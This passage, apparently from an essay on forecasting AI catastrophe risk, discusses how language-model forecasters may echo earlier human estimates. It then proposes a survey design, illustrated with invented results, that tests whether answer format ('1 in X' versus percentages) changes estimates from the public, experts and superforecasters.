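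The models agree with human experts on the order of magnitude, but this is not independent confirmation. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web before it answers, so it can easily find the medians from LEAP or the 2022 tournament. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) raises the same concern about forecasting in general, because models may also have seen human forecasts in their training data. Researchers could block pages that contain earlier estimates and see whether the answers change, although they can't remove what a model has already learned.

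The framing of a prompt can also change how well calibrated a language model's forecasts are. Researchers at FRI told Astral Codex Ten that when a forecasting model is instructed to assume that AI will advance very quickly, it raises all its estimates about AI without working out what the assumption implies. A careless instruction could therefore produce a high estimate that looks like the result of research.

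Nobody seems to have published a test of whether the dashboard's figures would fall if the models answered in "1 in X" form. This would be the easiest format experiment to run, because researchers could give each version of the question to each model hundreds of times in separate sessions and, unlike a person, the model wouldn't remember its earlier answers. Repetition would show precisely how one model responds to the format, but even 1,000 answers from that model wouldn't count as independent opinions. The result also wouldn't show how people respond, so it can't replace the missing experiment with superforecasters.

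### A design for AI catastrophe by 2050

Suppose a government wants to know how likely an AI catastrophe is by 2050, and how much the answer depends on whom it asks and how it asks them. A researcher recruits 1,200 members of the public, 300 domain experts and 60 superforecasters. The experts' fields are AI, biology, nuclear weapons and critical infrastructure. The researcher first asks all respondents whether they have ever given anyone a probability for such an event.

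Everyone then reads the same core question: "How likely is it that, by the end of 2050, AI will cause the deaths of at least 10% of the people alive, within a period of five years?" The question has to define what counts as causing the deaths, because some LEAP respondents thought AI was becoming so involved in every danger that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. One workable rule is that AI counts as the cause if an AI system acted on its own or gave people help they needed to do the damage. A virus that someone designed with essential help from AI would count, but a war between countries competing over computer chips wouldn't. Respondents apply the rule to two short examples to check that they've understood it, and anyone who gets one wrong sees an explanation and tries another.

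Within each group, half the respondents answer in percentages with decimals and half in "1 in X". Nobody sees comparison events at this stage, so any difference between the halves comes from the scale. Everyone has five minutes to answer. These first answers are the ones to use for comparing the groups, because all three get the same wording, time and information.

Only then does each group receive its own preparation.

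| Group | Preparation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| General public | A page on what AI can do, a page on how many people past disasters have killed, and practice with small numbers | 15 minutes |
| Domain experts | Base rates, earlier forecasts about AI that turned out wrong, and summaries of the fields they don't work in | 30 minutes |
| Superforecasters | A longer briefing on AI and the main routes to catastrophe, with time for their own research | 90 minutes |

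The Harvard survey is a good reason to ask the core question before this stage. Before Soares's talk, people who knew a lot about AI risk gave similar estimates to people who knew little. Afterwards, those with little prior knowledge had raised theirs by 12 percentage points on average, while none of the 10 self-described experts had raised theirs and two had lowered them. A researcher who had surveyed people only after the talk might have concluded that newcomers are naturally more worried than experts, when the talk had created the difference.

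The talk made one side's case, although the moderator raised objections. Someone worried about AI and a sceptic should write the briefings together to keep them balanced. After reading them, respondents answer the core question again on the same scale. They then answer it once more, assuming that governments introduce no new rules for AI, so that nobody can mistake an expectation of regulation for a belief that AI is safe. They also estimate the chance of AI disasters that kill at least 1,000 people and at least a million. Researchers can check the forecasts for 1,000 deaths much sooner.

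Respondents then answer 10 questions from the test with known probabilities, five in each format. This shows which format each group handles better on familiar kinds of risk and gives people time to forget their exact answers about AI. Finally, everyone answers the core question in the format they haven't yet used for it. Software converts this answer and shows it beside the previous one. If the two differ by more than a factor of ten, the respondent says which is closer to what she believes and why. The researcher keeps all the answers.

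The report gives each group's results separately, with no pooled figure, for each format and for the answers before and after preparation. For each, it states the median, the range that contains the middle half of the answers, the share of zeros and the share of people whose answers in the two formats differed by more than a factor of ten. It also analyses people who had stated a probability before separately from those who hadn't. AI models can answer the same questions in both formats, with and without access to the web, but their results belong in a separate table.

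If answers typically vary by three orders of magnitude, comparing the two halves of each group would show the average effect of the format to within about 0.3 orders of magnitude for the public, 0.7 for experts and 1.5 for superforecasters. The margin for superforecasters is too wide to be much use, but asking each person in the second format as well would narrow it. If each person's two answers typically differ by one order of magnitude, the average change among 60 superforecasters would be accurate to within about 0.25 orders of magnitude, or a factor of less than two. This could still understate the effect of the format, because some people will remember their first answer and convert it to the second format.

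### Two possible results

In the first invented result, the format makes almost no difference. The last two columns give the typical error, in orders of magnitude, on the questions with known answers.

| Group | AI catastrophe, percentages | AI catastrophe, "1 in X" | Error, percentages | Error, "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 3% | 1 in 40 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Domain experts | 2% | 1 in 60 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
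| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 1 in 300 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The experts' estimate is five times the superforecasters' on both scales, so the choice of scale doesn't explain the gap. If the gap remains after the briefings, it probably doesn't come from a lack of the information in them. The researcher has no reason to give the groups different formats and can use percentages for everyone in future.

A reader still couldn't conclude from the superforecasters' smaller errors on the known risks that they are right about AI, because there are statistics on those risks but none on catastrophes caused by AI. She could conclude that a safety measure is justified by either group's estimates if it is worth its cost at a risk of 0.3% or more.

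In the second invented result, the format matters a great deal.

| Group | AI catastrophe, percentages | AI catastrophe, "1 in X" | Error, percentages | Error, "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 3% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Domain experts | 2% | 1 in 2,000 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 1 in 2,500 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The public's estimate falls by a factor of 30,000, the experts' by 40 and the superforecasters' by 10. On the known risks, asking for "1 in X" makes the public less accurate and makes no difference to the other two groups. This interaction is a good reason to use percentages when asking the public about known risks, but it doesn't show that 3% is closer to the truth about AI. The researcher can report only that the public considers a catastrophe unlikely and has no stable number in mind.

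The experts' estimate is five times the superforecasters' when both groups answer in percentages, but only 1.25 times when they answer in "1 in X". Anyone who saw only the percentages would think the two groups disagreed strongly about AI, but most of the gap depends on the scale. The known risks don't show which scale to believe, since both groups did equally well on either one.

This result would strengthen Narayanan and Kapoor's case. If a measure is worth its cost only when the risk is above 0.1%, both groups' percentages would justify it but their "1 in X" answers would not, so the government's decision would depend on the answer scale. The first result wouldn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because people can give the same wrong answer on two scales. But even after the second result, the government could justify a measure cheap enough to be worthwhile at a risk of 1 in 2,500, the lowest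 of the experts' and superforecasters' four medians.
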